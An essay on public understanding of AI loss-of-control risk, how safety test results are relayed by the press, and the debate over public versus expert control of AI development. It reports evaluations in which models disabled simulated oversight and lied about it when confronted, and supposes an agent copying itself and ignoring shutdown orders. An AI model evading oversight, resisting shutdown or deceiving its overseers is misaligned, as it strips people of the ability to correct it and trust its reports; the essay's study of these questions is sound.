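# Public understanding of AI loss-of-control risks and the public's say in AI development

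## What loss of control over AI means and how the public hears about it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Many researchers regard it as a possible danger of very capable systems, and AI companies and outside evaluators test new models for abilities and behaviors that could lead to it. Few people outside the field read the results, and most learn of them from the news. Their beliefs about the risk are relevant to a political dispute over whether the public should help decide which AI abilities companies build, how fast, and under what safety conditions.

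### Control, misuse and malfunction

AI controllability is the extent to which people can direct, correct, limit or shut down an AI system. A chatbot that answers questions in a browser window is easy to switch off, but an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself with software tools, gives its operators more to watch and less time to step in.

Loss of control lies at the far end of that scale, but writers disagree about where it begins. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts published in February 2026, defines it more narrowly, as systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely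 costly or impossible. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced systems or superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental work). Its own taxonomy distinguishes "deviation", which does little harm and is easy to end, from "bounded" loss of control, which does severe harm but can still be stopped, and "strict" loss of control, which does severe harm and cannot readily be stopped. A survey respondent who worries about AI "escaping control" might have any of these in mind.

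Deliberate misuse and ordinary malfunctions are different from loss of control. When a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her parents for money, the software is still under human control and does exactly what its user wants. In an ordinary malfunction, the system gets something wrong and people can correct it. In 2024, for example, Google's AI-written search summaries advised users to put glue on pizza. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) recounts how the story spread on social media and then in the press, and how the backlash led Google to adjust the feature. An example of loss of control has to be hypothetical, such as an AI agent that runs a firm's servers, copies itself to machines the firm cannot reach, and keeps working after its operators order it to stop.

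Loss of control overlaps with other categories of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it under malfunctions, alongside reliability problems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Loss of control can also be passive, with no AI system resisting people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a society that depends on AI for so long that it loses essential skills, or cannot agree to switch the systems off. Safety evaluations test mostly for the active form, in which a system undermines oversight.

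In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and stronger ones now exist. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the evidence as evidence of component capabilities, not proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

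### From a laboratory test to a survey answer

Many people relay a finding of this kind before it reaches the public. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great alarm, while serious ones cause little. Borrowing from communications theory, they called everyone who passes on news of a hazard a "station": the scientist who assesses it, public agencies, journalists, activists, friends. Each station drops some of the message, strengthens other parts and adds something of its own, in effect sending on a new message. Their main example of amplification was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater opposition to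 nuclear power. Their example of the reverse, which they called attenuation, was indoor radon, a well-documented hazard in which the public took little interest.

Findings about loss of control usually start with safety evaluations, which test whether an AI system can or will behave dangerously, often in an invented scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when the researchers confronted them, produced false statements about what they had done.

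Selection begins with the choice of what to test. In 1984, according to Kasperson and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency studied a fumigant mainly in food and groundwater, the sources that worried the public, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Uuk and colleagues point out that in AI research, null results attract less attention than striking ones. None of their 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. They also caution that thin evidence does not show that the most dangerous abilities are absent, because nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test for them.

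The researchers then publish a paper, or the developer puts the result in a system card, the document in which it reports a model's abilities and safety test results. A good account gives the instructions, the number of trials and how often the behaviour appeared. Summaries give less detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the words "at all costs" and the fact that the oversight was simulated, but its sentence on the experiment omits how often the behaviour appeared. The report also defines its terms, but people who repeat the terms rarely include the definitions. It uses "deception" to mean behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming that the system is conscious. A newspaper reader who sees the word will probably assume an intention to mislead.

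Outlets covered that report differently. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) opened with the experts' doubts, saying that the trajectory of general-purpose AI remains "deeply uncertain" even as evidence of its effects builds up. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* gave loss of control half a sentence, saying that systems had become better at working autonomously, "although the risk of loss of control still exists". Though not false, this could on its own lead readers to think that today's systems can already break free. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, followed the report's own order and began with deepfakes, biological and chemical risks and cyberattacks. Three articles are too few to characterise the press, but they show that coverage can weaken the report's message as well as amplify it.

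Journalists can also add a vivid image, a human motive or an expert who thinks the whole idea absurd. Kasperson and colleagues named four features of information that they expected to affect public concern: its volume, the degree of dispute, dramatisation, and the associations that particular words carry. A large volume of coverage can raise concern even when every story is accurate.

Politicians and campaigners who take up a finding usually want it to support a policy, such as a ban, a new regulator or looser rules. They tend to leave out the instruction given to the model and the number of trials, because these details do little to support their case. Kasperson and colleagues expected political conflict over a hazard to harden opinion. They expected groups to interpret the hazard ideologically and escalate their rhetoric, and people then to interpret later news according to the side they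 had joined.

When pollsters ask people whether they worry about losing control of AI, they can't tell from the answer whether the worry came from the test, a headline, a speech or a film. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. They distinguish perceptions (what people think AI is and does), attitudes (how favourably they judge it), opinions (the judgements they put into words) and trust, and complain that researchers often use the terms interchangeably. They also found that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, was almost absent from the empirical studies. So although there is a lot of research on public attitudes to AI, little of it concerns the systems that loss-of-control warnings are about.

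### How people judge technical risks

An old explanation for disagreement between experts and the public, known as the deficit model, is that the public lacks facts and will move towards the experts' opinion once scientists supply them. Its critics, who now include most researchers in science communication, object that it leaves out values, emotions and social ties. Biały and colleagues agree with the critics about AI, arguing that people may trust an AI diagnosis because they trust the health system that uses it, whatever they know about the software. The model is also hard to apply to loss of control because experts have no agreed answer to pass on. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others dismiss such outcomes. Supplying facts might still help in some cases, such as when someone believes that a simulated test was a real escape.

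The psychologist Paul Slovic looked instead at what people mean when they call something risky. A technical assessor typically multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths:

0.001 × 10,000 = 1 × 10

Most people do not treat the two as equal. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed research in which people rated hazards on many qualities, and the ratings clustered along two dimensions. One was dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood, or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread predicted how strictly people wanted the authorities to regulate a hazard better than unfamiliarity did.

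A machine that nobody can switch off would presumably score high on both dimensions too, although the finding comes from research on older hazards. The same research helps to explain why a test that hurts nobody can cause alarm. According to Kasperson and colleagues, people treat some events as signals that worse may follow. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory is such a signal, while a train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little wider disturbance because people think they understand trains.

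That does not make public reactions arbitrary. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that social processes substantially shaped the events' consequences, but that the amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks and events. Kasperson and colleagues even denied that there is a "true" risk for society to distort. Anyone can check a news story against a system card. Even if a true risk exists, though, it is much harder to establish whether the public worries too much or too little about losing control of AI while experts disagree so widely about the odds.

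Framing is the choice of which aspects of an event to stress, which shapes the causes and remedies a report suggests. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found recurring disputes over how AI comes about, whether it is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. Reports can describe the same oversight experiment from either side of the dispute about minds. A report that treats the AI as a tool would describe software that followed a reckless instruction, and the remedy would be better instructions and more testing. Another might use anthropomorphic language, which attributes human thoughts, motives or character to a machine, and say that the AI lied to its makers. The natural remedy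 would then be to stop building such systems.

### What "democratising AI" can mean

Calls to democratise AI are common, and they do not all ask for the same thing. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separated four meanings:

- **Use:** making AI tools cheap and simple enough for a wide range of people.
- **Development:** letting more people build AI. More than 1,000 volunteers, for example, developed the language model BLOOM.
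- **Profits:** spreading the money that AI earns, for instance through taxes, a basic income, or a "windfall clause" that would bind a company to donate part of any profits on the scale of 1% of world output.
- **Governance:** spreading influence over decisions about how people use, build and share AI.

These aims can conflict. If citizens had a real say and chose to restrict access to a dangerous model, governance would become more democratic, but use and development would become less so. Seger and colleagues give governance priority in such cases, and would prefer that companies call their aim "broad accessibility" if they merely want more customers or contributors. Timing also matters, because a public decision to restrict a model can achieve little once copies circulate freely. In 2023 Meta limited access to the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers a model learns in training) to approved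 researchers, but the weights leaked about a week later.

Decisions in AI governance vary widely in importance. Democratic input is any process through which members of the public influence decisions about AI, from surveys to binding votes, and companies have already experimented with it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as early steps. In Anthropic's project, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for a chatbot. This kind of exercise can influence whether the chatbot takes sides on a moral controversy, but it does not affect development priorities, which are the choices about which AI abilities to build, how fast, and under what safety conditions. A company could follow the public's wishes on every answer its chatbot gives and still decide alone to train a far more autonomous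 successor, and controllability depends mostly on decisions of that kind.

People disagree about how much say the public should have in setting priorities for AI development. Some argue that the public should have a say because everyone would bear the consequences of a loss of control. Others would leave the decisions to experts and elected governments, arguing that they are better placed to weigh technical evidence and can be held accountable for the result. Still others object that consultation is not democratic if companies can ignore it. Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on facts: what people believe about losing control of AI and how firmly they believe it, how accurately the press reports safety findings, what changes people's minds, what citizens recommend after they have had time and expert help to deliberate, and whether public opinion has ever changed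 a law or a company's plans.

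## The case for giving the public a say over AI development

People who want the public to have a say in AI development differ on how much power it should have. A veto would let the public stop a company from building a system, but not choose what the company built instead. A vote on priorities would let the public choose, for instance, between medical tools and more autonomous agents, or between a faster and a slower timetable. A consultation would let people give their views, but the company or government could ignore them. Supporters appeal to consent, values, knowledge, conflicts of interest and legitimacy, and some of these arguments justify much more power than others.

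### Consent to a shared risk

If a company loses control of a very capable system, the harm could reach people who never bought its products and live in countries where it has no office. The consent argument holds that people exposed to a grave risk are owed a say in whether anyone takes it. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* compares AI companies to a fertiliser maker in Toronto that announces a new compound which might explode and kill everyone in North America. Nobody would let the firm decide alone whether to take that gamble. The comparison is loaded, because a fertiliser offers nothing like the benefits that AI companies promise. The authorities in the example also step in without a vote, so the example supports a ban more directly than a public say.

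The best-known demand of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. It has no legal force, although US legislators have since introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

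The prohibition ends only when both conditions hold, so the public has only a veto. It could keep the prohibition in place even if nearly every scientist thought a system safe, but it could not lift the prohibition while scientists had serious doubts. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. His description fits only the first condition, which a safety regulator could enforce without consulting the public.

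The signatories did not define buy-in. It could mean a majority in a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, in one country or in all of them. Hardin reports that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said it had asked "humanity" and found that people thought the race unacceptable. But the poll covered only the United States, where 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. It is also unclear how soon a prohibition would affect anyone. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected that no reasonable version would substantially slow AI development over the following few years. He was judging the systems of 2025, and his expectation becomes less reliable as companies get closer to superintelligence.

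People's use of AI is weak evidence that they consent to its development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came close to arguing otherwise on The a16z Show, his firm's podcast, when he said that American voters sound panicked in polls but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI". This is a reasonable warning about polls, since what people do with a product is often better evidence of what they think of it than what they tell an interviewer. But people who use a chatbot have not thereby agreed that its maker may build something far more powerful. And 51% of American adults did not use chatbots at all, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported by TechSpot, yet they too would suffer in any catastrophe.

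Defenders of search engines and social networks make a similar argument, that anyone who dislikes the rules can leave. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) raised three objections to it in *Lecture I*. First, one person's consent has little moral force when refusing would change nothing, because if enough other people accept, the person who refuses lives with the consequences anyway. Second, staying implies consent only where there is a reasonable alternative, and a choice between two badly run services authorises neither. Third, "take it or leave it" is not how equals settle the terms on which they live together. The first objection applies even more strongly to loss of control than to social media. People who close an account escape at least some of the platform's power, but they could not opt out of a world that contained an uncontrollable superintelligence.

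A harder objection is that refusing to build superintelligence is also risky. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models count only the interests of people now alive, who will all eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. In many versions of the models, going ahead is the better choice despite a high probability of catastrophe. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom added that counting only these people's interests was one component of a fuller moral view, and not the view he would endorse overall. Even so, a public veto would impose a delay on people with fatal illnesses who might prefer to take the risk.

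Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes the gamble look more attractive, but surgeons ask for consent before they operate, and the comparison doesn't show that a company is entitled to take the gamble on everyone's behalf. The main difficulty is that billions of patients would share a single operation. If each of them had to agree, one objector could stop any project, and one dying patient could object just as validly to stopping it. Consent therefore has to be a collective decision, in which the losing side bears a risk or a delay that it voted against. Someone also has to choose who gets to decide. A vote held only in the United States would exclude most of the people at risk, and according to a comment in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries.

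These problems weaken the argument, but it still supports a collective public veto over risks that nobody can avoid individually. It gives little support to public control over ordinary products, which people can decline to use.

### How much risk is worth taking

Experts may be able to estimate a risk. They have no special authority on how much of it people should accept, or for what benefit. Suppose that Ana and Ben both believe an estimate that a new system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. They score the possible outcomes on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and carrying on without the system is 100. Ana thinks that new cures and great wealth would transform people's lives, and gives success a score of 150. Ben thinks that most people need security and company more than extra wealth, and gives it 110. The expected scores for going ahead are:

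Ana: 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 0 = 120

Ben: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 0 = 88

Ana would proceed, because 120 is more than 100, and Ben would not. Ana would accept a risk of up to about 33% (1 − 100/150), and Ben would accept up to about 9% (1 − 100/110). More research might move the estimate from 20% to 15% or 30%, but Ana and Ben would still disagree.

The economist Charles Jones got the same result with a more formal model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asked what chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth, and found that the answer depended heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level. One common assumption is that the gain in wellbeing is the natural logarithm of *c*, so that every doubling adds the same amount. A fifty-fold rise is then worth between five and six times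 as much as a doubling (3.91 against 0.69). A more cautious assumption, with a risk aversion coefficient of 2, makes the gain 1 − 1/*c*, which can never exceed 1. A fifty-fold rise is then worth less than twice as much as a doubling (0.98 against 0.5).

SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, recounts that people in Jones's simple model would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a fifty-fold rise in consumption if their utility is logarithmic. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or more, they become far more conservative. Economists could treat the coefficient as a technical question and measure people's risk aversion, but that means finding out what people prefer, which is already a form of consultation. How people gamble with money may also be a poor guide to how they would, or should, gamble with human survival.

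People might weigh other things besides wealth. Someone who cares about future generations will count extinction as a much greater loss than someone who counts only the living. People also differ on how much authority they would give to machines that worked perfectly. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence could end democracy even if it never escaped control, because people would be tempted to let a more competent system set their rules and then their priorities. Lazar and Pascal would refuse such an arrangement, but they accept that others might welcome it, and no safety evaluation could settle that disagreement.

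The roles of experts and the public are harder to separate in practice than in the example. Specialists give very different estimates of the risk of losing control, and choosing the lowest one does not in itself express a value. The fact that experts have no special authority over values also does not show that a majority has it. The argument does support a vote on priorities, by citizens or their elected representatives, because the disagreement is about which benefits justify which risks. A yes-or-no vote on one system would reveal little about how voters weigh the two. Voters could instead set a maximum acceptable risk and leave specialists to judge whether a given system exceeds it.

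### Whether many judges know more than a few

Supporters also argue that, apart from any right to decide, the public would make better decisions. The oldest mathematical version of this argument is a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right then rises toward 100% as the group grows (counting only odd numbers of voters, to avoid ties).

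With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

All three right: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

Exactly two right: 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432

Majority right: 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The group is right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any member alone. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%. But if each of the three is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time (0.064 + 0.288), and a majority of 101 such voters would be right about 2% of the time. So the theorem supports a public vote only if people do better than a coin toss on the question. Critics who point to public ignorance about AI deny that they do.

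Independence is at least as serious a problem. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but people who have seen the same evidence still tend to make the same mistakes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Suppose that news coverage of AI safety tests is sound three times out of four, and that each reader judges correctly 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it misleads. Each reader is then right 60% of the time overall. A very large crowd will almost always be right when the coverage is sound and almost always wrong when it misleads, so its accuracy levels off at 75% however many people vote.

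Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. They argue that this theorem restores the importance of deliberation and education, which seem to matter little if numbers alone guarantee the right answer. For AI, it also makes accurate press coverage important, because adding voters does not correct an error they all took from the same story.

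Condorcet's theorem also requires a question with a correct answer. Whether a certain model will disable its monitoring software when told to shut down has a correct answer, but specialists with access to the model are likely to answer it better than the public. Whether a 5% risk of catastrophe is acceptable may have no correct answer. People who defend public participation because the choice is about values can't also rely on the theorem for the same choice, unless they think value judgements can be correct.

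In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes an argument that depends less on each voter's accuracy. It draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. The best individuals tend to approach a problem in similar ways and so get stuck at the same point, whereas someone in a mixed group may see a way forward. Because nobody can know in advance whose perspective a political problem will need, Landemore concludes that including everyone, or a random sample of everyone, is the safest choice. The model makes the demanding assumptions that members are reasonably capable and that they recognise a better answer when someone proposes it. People may not recognise the better answer to a technical question, such as how to interpret an AI model's internal workings.

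The argument for giving the public a say is more convincing when it concerns a technology's social effects. The Conversation recalled the meeting at Asilomar, California, almost 50 years earlier, where scientists and policymakers debated the future of genetic engineering with little public involvement. The article argued that a broader group would probably have put cost and access on the agenda. Its suggestion that this might have prevented today's unaffordable gene therapies is speculative, but patients and their families would very likely have asked about the price.

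In *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025) gives a current example from India, which restricts ultrasound scans because some parents abort girls. Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI, says that language models make the restriction easy to get around. Developers who do nearly all their testing elsewhere do not notice. People in India can report such a problem without having any power over the developer, if somebody listens, so the knowledge argument alone justifies only consultation.

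### Companies that judge their own risks

AI companies run many of the safety evaluations on their own models, write the system cards and then decide whether to release the models. They also earn money from releasing them. Even at an honest company, this conflict of interest can lead staff to choose an easier test, interpret an ambiguous result generously or set a release date before the tests are finished.

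Suppose a company worth $500 billion stands to make a $100 billion profit from a system that has a 5% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $500 billion (5% of $10 trillion), far more than the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $25 billion (5% of $500 billion), against an expected gain of $95 billion (95% of $100 billion). It would therefore expect to gain by proceeding, even if everyone at the company had estimated the risk correctly.

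This exaggerates the conflict in one respect, because executives and their families would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. That gives them a strong personal reason for caution, though a weaker one if they believe a rival will build the same system anyway. Lazar and Pascal doubt that good intentions or unusual corporate structures can solve the problem. They argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, financial interests will determine its agenda. They cite the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days under pressure from staff and investors.

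Few Americans trust technology companies to put society first. But a conflict of interest is only a reason to have someone else decide, and that need not be the public. When a judge owns shares in a company on trial, another judge takes the case. Independent auditors or a public regulator with power to block a release would answer most of the objection to companies deciding for themselves. Members of the public also have interests of their own, as customers, employees and holders of pension funds. Campaigners are not neutral either. The Future of Life Institute, for example, published its poll together with the petition that the poll supported.

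A public consultation can reduce a company's conflict of interest only if someone without a stake in the answer sets the agenda, because a company that chooses the questions can leave out its most profitable plans. If regulators also depend on the industry for expertise or future jobs, the case for a public veto as a last resort is stronger.

### Power that people can accept as rightful

Even an expert with perfect judgement and no money at stake might lack the right to decide for everyone else. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that anyone who exercises power over others must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the one to hold it. Good aims meet only the first requirement, so power also needs fair procedures, such as giving reasons and allowing appeals, and must be held by people with the authority to use it. Otherwise, Lazar argues, it threatens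 individual freedom, social equality and people's ability to shape their shared life, even when it benefits them.

Lazar gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted to use smartphones to trace the contacts of infected people. A central database would have helped but reduced privacy. Apple and Google, which controlled the phones' software, chose a decentralised design that could not feed into manual contact tracing. They may have balanced these aims correctly, but Lazar objects that two companies made a decision that belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

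In *Lecture I*, Lazar applies the same reasoning to laboratories that aim to build artificial general intelligence. Their researchers usually ask how to align such a system with human values, but Lazar asks why they think they are democratically authorised to build it. A company could answer that it makes products and does not govern anybody. It could add that inventors have always changed other people's lives without a vote, and that a legislature that has not banned a technology has arguably permitted it. This reply is fair for most inventions but less persuasive when the company itself predicts that its invention will transform every part of society, because Lazar's standards become stricter as power affects people more deeply, covers more of their lives and lies in fewer hands.

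The legal scholar Gilad Abiri considers legitimacy by asking whether people believe that those with power over them hold it rightfully. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent system can provoke a crisis if people do not accept its makers' authority. Social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet they faced public revolt and new regulation over who had made the rules.

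Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposed a remedy. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution, and the version Abiri examined was the company's own work. Abiri would have the public write one for each jurisdiction and require, or strongly encourage, developers to train all frontier models on it. The process has four stages:

1. A campaign of public education explains AI and what a constitution for it would do.
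2. Citizens propose principles and raise concerns through hearings, assemblies and online consultations.
3. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives drafts the text in private, so that its members can bargain and compromise.
4. The public debates the draft and ratifies it, by referendum or through an elected body.

Public bodies that Abiri calls AI courts would then work through concrete cases to show developers how the principles apply. Abiri presents this as a thought experiment, which assumes that training on written principles works as its developers say. If it does not, the public could ratify a document that has little effect on how a model behaves, and popular approval could give people misplaced confidence in a system that nobody can control. The plan also covers only how models behave, so it could leave development priorities to the companies.

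Lazar and Pascal go further and ask for a "democratic greenlight" before anyone builds artificial general intelligence. They welcome companies' experiments with public input, but point out that a company that accepts input still controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome. If legitimacy requires that people authorise the power over them, consultation is not enough. Abiri's ratification vote would let people authorise the rules that models follow, and a greenlight would let them authorise the decision to build. A greenlight, like the *Statement on Superintelligence*, would also make companies wait until enough people agree, whereas an ordinary veto lets them carry on until enough people organise to stop them.

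## The case for leaving the decisions to experts and elected governments

People who would rather not give the public direct power over AI development disagree about who should have it. Some trust the specialists inside AI companies, who know the systems best. Others prefer regulators and legislatures, which answer to voters, at least indirectly, and have no product to sell. Both groups use many of the same arguments against public control, though some support one group's position more than the other's.

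### Whether the public can judge the evidence

Suppose an AI model disables its monitoring software in 3 of 200 trials. Judging how much this matters requires knowing what the researchers told the model to do, whether it could recognise the situation as a test, and whether it would act the same way in real use. Few people have the training for that, and even fewer can examine the model.

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the general argument in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925). He thought people respond to a simplified picture of the world, which they build from news reports and stereotypes because they lack the time and direct experience to form a better one. His argument applied to intelligent people too, since a brilliant surgeon may know nothing about banking law. He concluded that in most disputes the public could do little more than back one group of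 insiders against another.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a moral objection to an electorate that decides serious matters incompetently. He compares the electorate to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence or could not follow it, the defendant would have good reason to reject their verdict, because the state would enforce it whether or not it was right. Voters have little incentive to do better, since one vote almost never changes a result. Brennan's alternative is epistocracy, which gives better-informed people more political power, for instance by granting extra votes to those who pass a test. By his standard of competence, a referendum on whether to release a particular AI model could be unjust even if it happened to produce the right answer.

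The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but rejected the idea of government by experts. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he compared the citizen to someone with a tight shoe, who knows where it pinches even though the shoemaker knows how to mend it. He also expected experts who lost touch with ordinary people to become a class with its own interests.

This reply works well when people already use a system and can report faults that its developers missed, as in Siddarth's example from India. It works less well for loss of control, because nobody can say from experience where it would do harm. People know what they would least like to lose, but that does not help anyone interpret a result of 3 failures in 200 trials.

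Experts may also fail Brennan's jury standard. A specialist in machine learning may be as ignorant as anyone else about war, labour markets or the law, and a decision to build a far more autonomous system could affect all three. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that reasonable people disagree so deeply about values that no expert, even in ethics, can simply show that one set of rules for AI systems is correct. Supporters of democracy hope that public agreement can justify the rules instead. Steingrüber and Baum also doubt this, and they warn supporters against relying on Condorcet's theorem, because experts could hold a majority vote among themselves and claim the same benefit.

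### Company experts or public officials

On technical grounds, company staff have the best claim to decide, because they can inspect a model before its release, repeat a test the same afternoon and switch the model off. But much of what companies decide is not technical. An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, urges campaigners to resist companies that present political choices as purely technical, and to ask who funds the research, who owns the data and who decides what counts as progress.

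Lippmann would probably not have chosen company staff either. He thought experts should stand apart from the people who make the decisions, and an evaluator whose employer profits from a release is not independent in that way. A public regulator comes closer to that independence, provided it can obtain its own evidence. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* points out that a handful of private firms hold most of the relevant expertise, which allows them to write the terms of their own regulation.

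Aviation has had a similar problem. The US regulator relied on Boeing employees for much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Legislators usually know less than regulators, but voters can remove them. Legislators can also give a regulator the money to hire specialists and the legal power to test unreleased AI models. Without that money and power, a regulator mostly has to rely on what companies tell it.

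### Whether elected institutions already represent the public

Many calls to democratise AI ask for more people to take part in more decisions, from a system's design to its use. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes them. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, who disagree with much of the paper, reconstruct one of its main arguments roughly as follows:

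1. Participation costs money and time, and may lead to worse decisions.
2. These costs can be worth paying to make power legitimate, where an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives and involves them in a system of cooperation.
3. AI adds nothing new of this kind. It coerces people only in areas such as the courts, where the state already does so, and its pervasive effects come from the society around it.
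4. Calls for public participation in AI therefore rest on weak grounds.

Himmelreich argues that further public participation in AI decisions would be redundant because it overlaps with existing institutions. For example, when software advises a judge on bail, the judge has the power to jail someone, and an elected legislature can already regulate or ban the software. Participation also takes time, which can lead to injustice because retired people, for instance, might find it easier to attend a series of evening hearings than someone with two jobs. Himmelreich still wants AI governance to be democratic, but he would achieve this by making administrative and executive bodies more democratic, not by adding participation.

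Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts have all adopted it, and they count this as a form of coercion. That is a loose use of the word, since living with a technology one can't avoid is different from obeying a court order. But for loss of control, their reply doesn't depend on calling this coercion. A system that nobody could stop would have pervasive effects of its own, so the claim that AI adds nothing new is much less plausible here than it is for bail software. The objection of redundancy may still hold, because a legislature can pass laws on superintelligence as well as on bail.

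Those laws might not reflect what the public wants. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* quotes findings that more than 80% of Americans believe elected officials don't care what people like them think, and that seven in ten say ordinary people have too little influence over Congress. Himmelreich could answer that this is a reason to reform Congress, but reform might take longer than the development of a dangerous system, and a temporary assembly would be easier to set up.

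Another argument for public participation does not depend on it producing better decisions. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that developers treat people as equals only if they listen to those whose lives their systems affect. The paper cites an experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80% of the groups left it unchanged. They may have valued being heard, but the paper acknowledges that they may instead have discovered that the algorithm had already found the best division. Each person would also have far less influence on a national decision about AI than a member of a small group has on the group's decision.

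### Majorities, minorities and other countries

A majority can impose heavy losses on a minority for a small gain. Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether to speed up development of an AI agent that does office work. Cheaper services would save 600 of them $1,000 a year each, while the other 400 would each lose $20,000 a year in wages. If everyone votes in their own interest, the proposal passes by 600 to 400, although the winners gain $600,000 a year and the losers lose $8 million.

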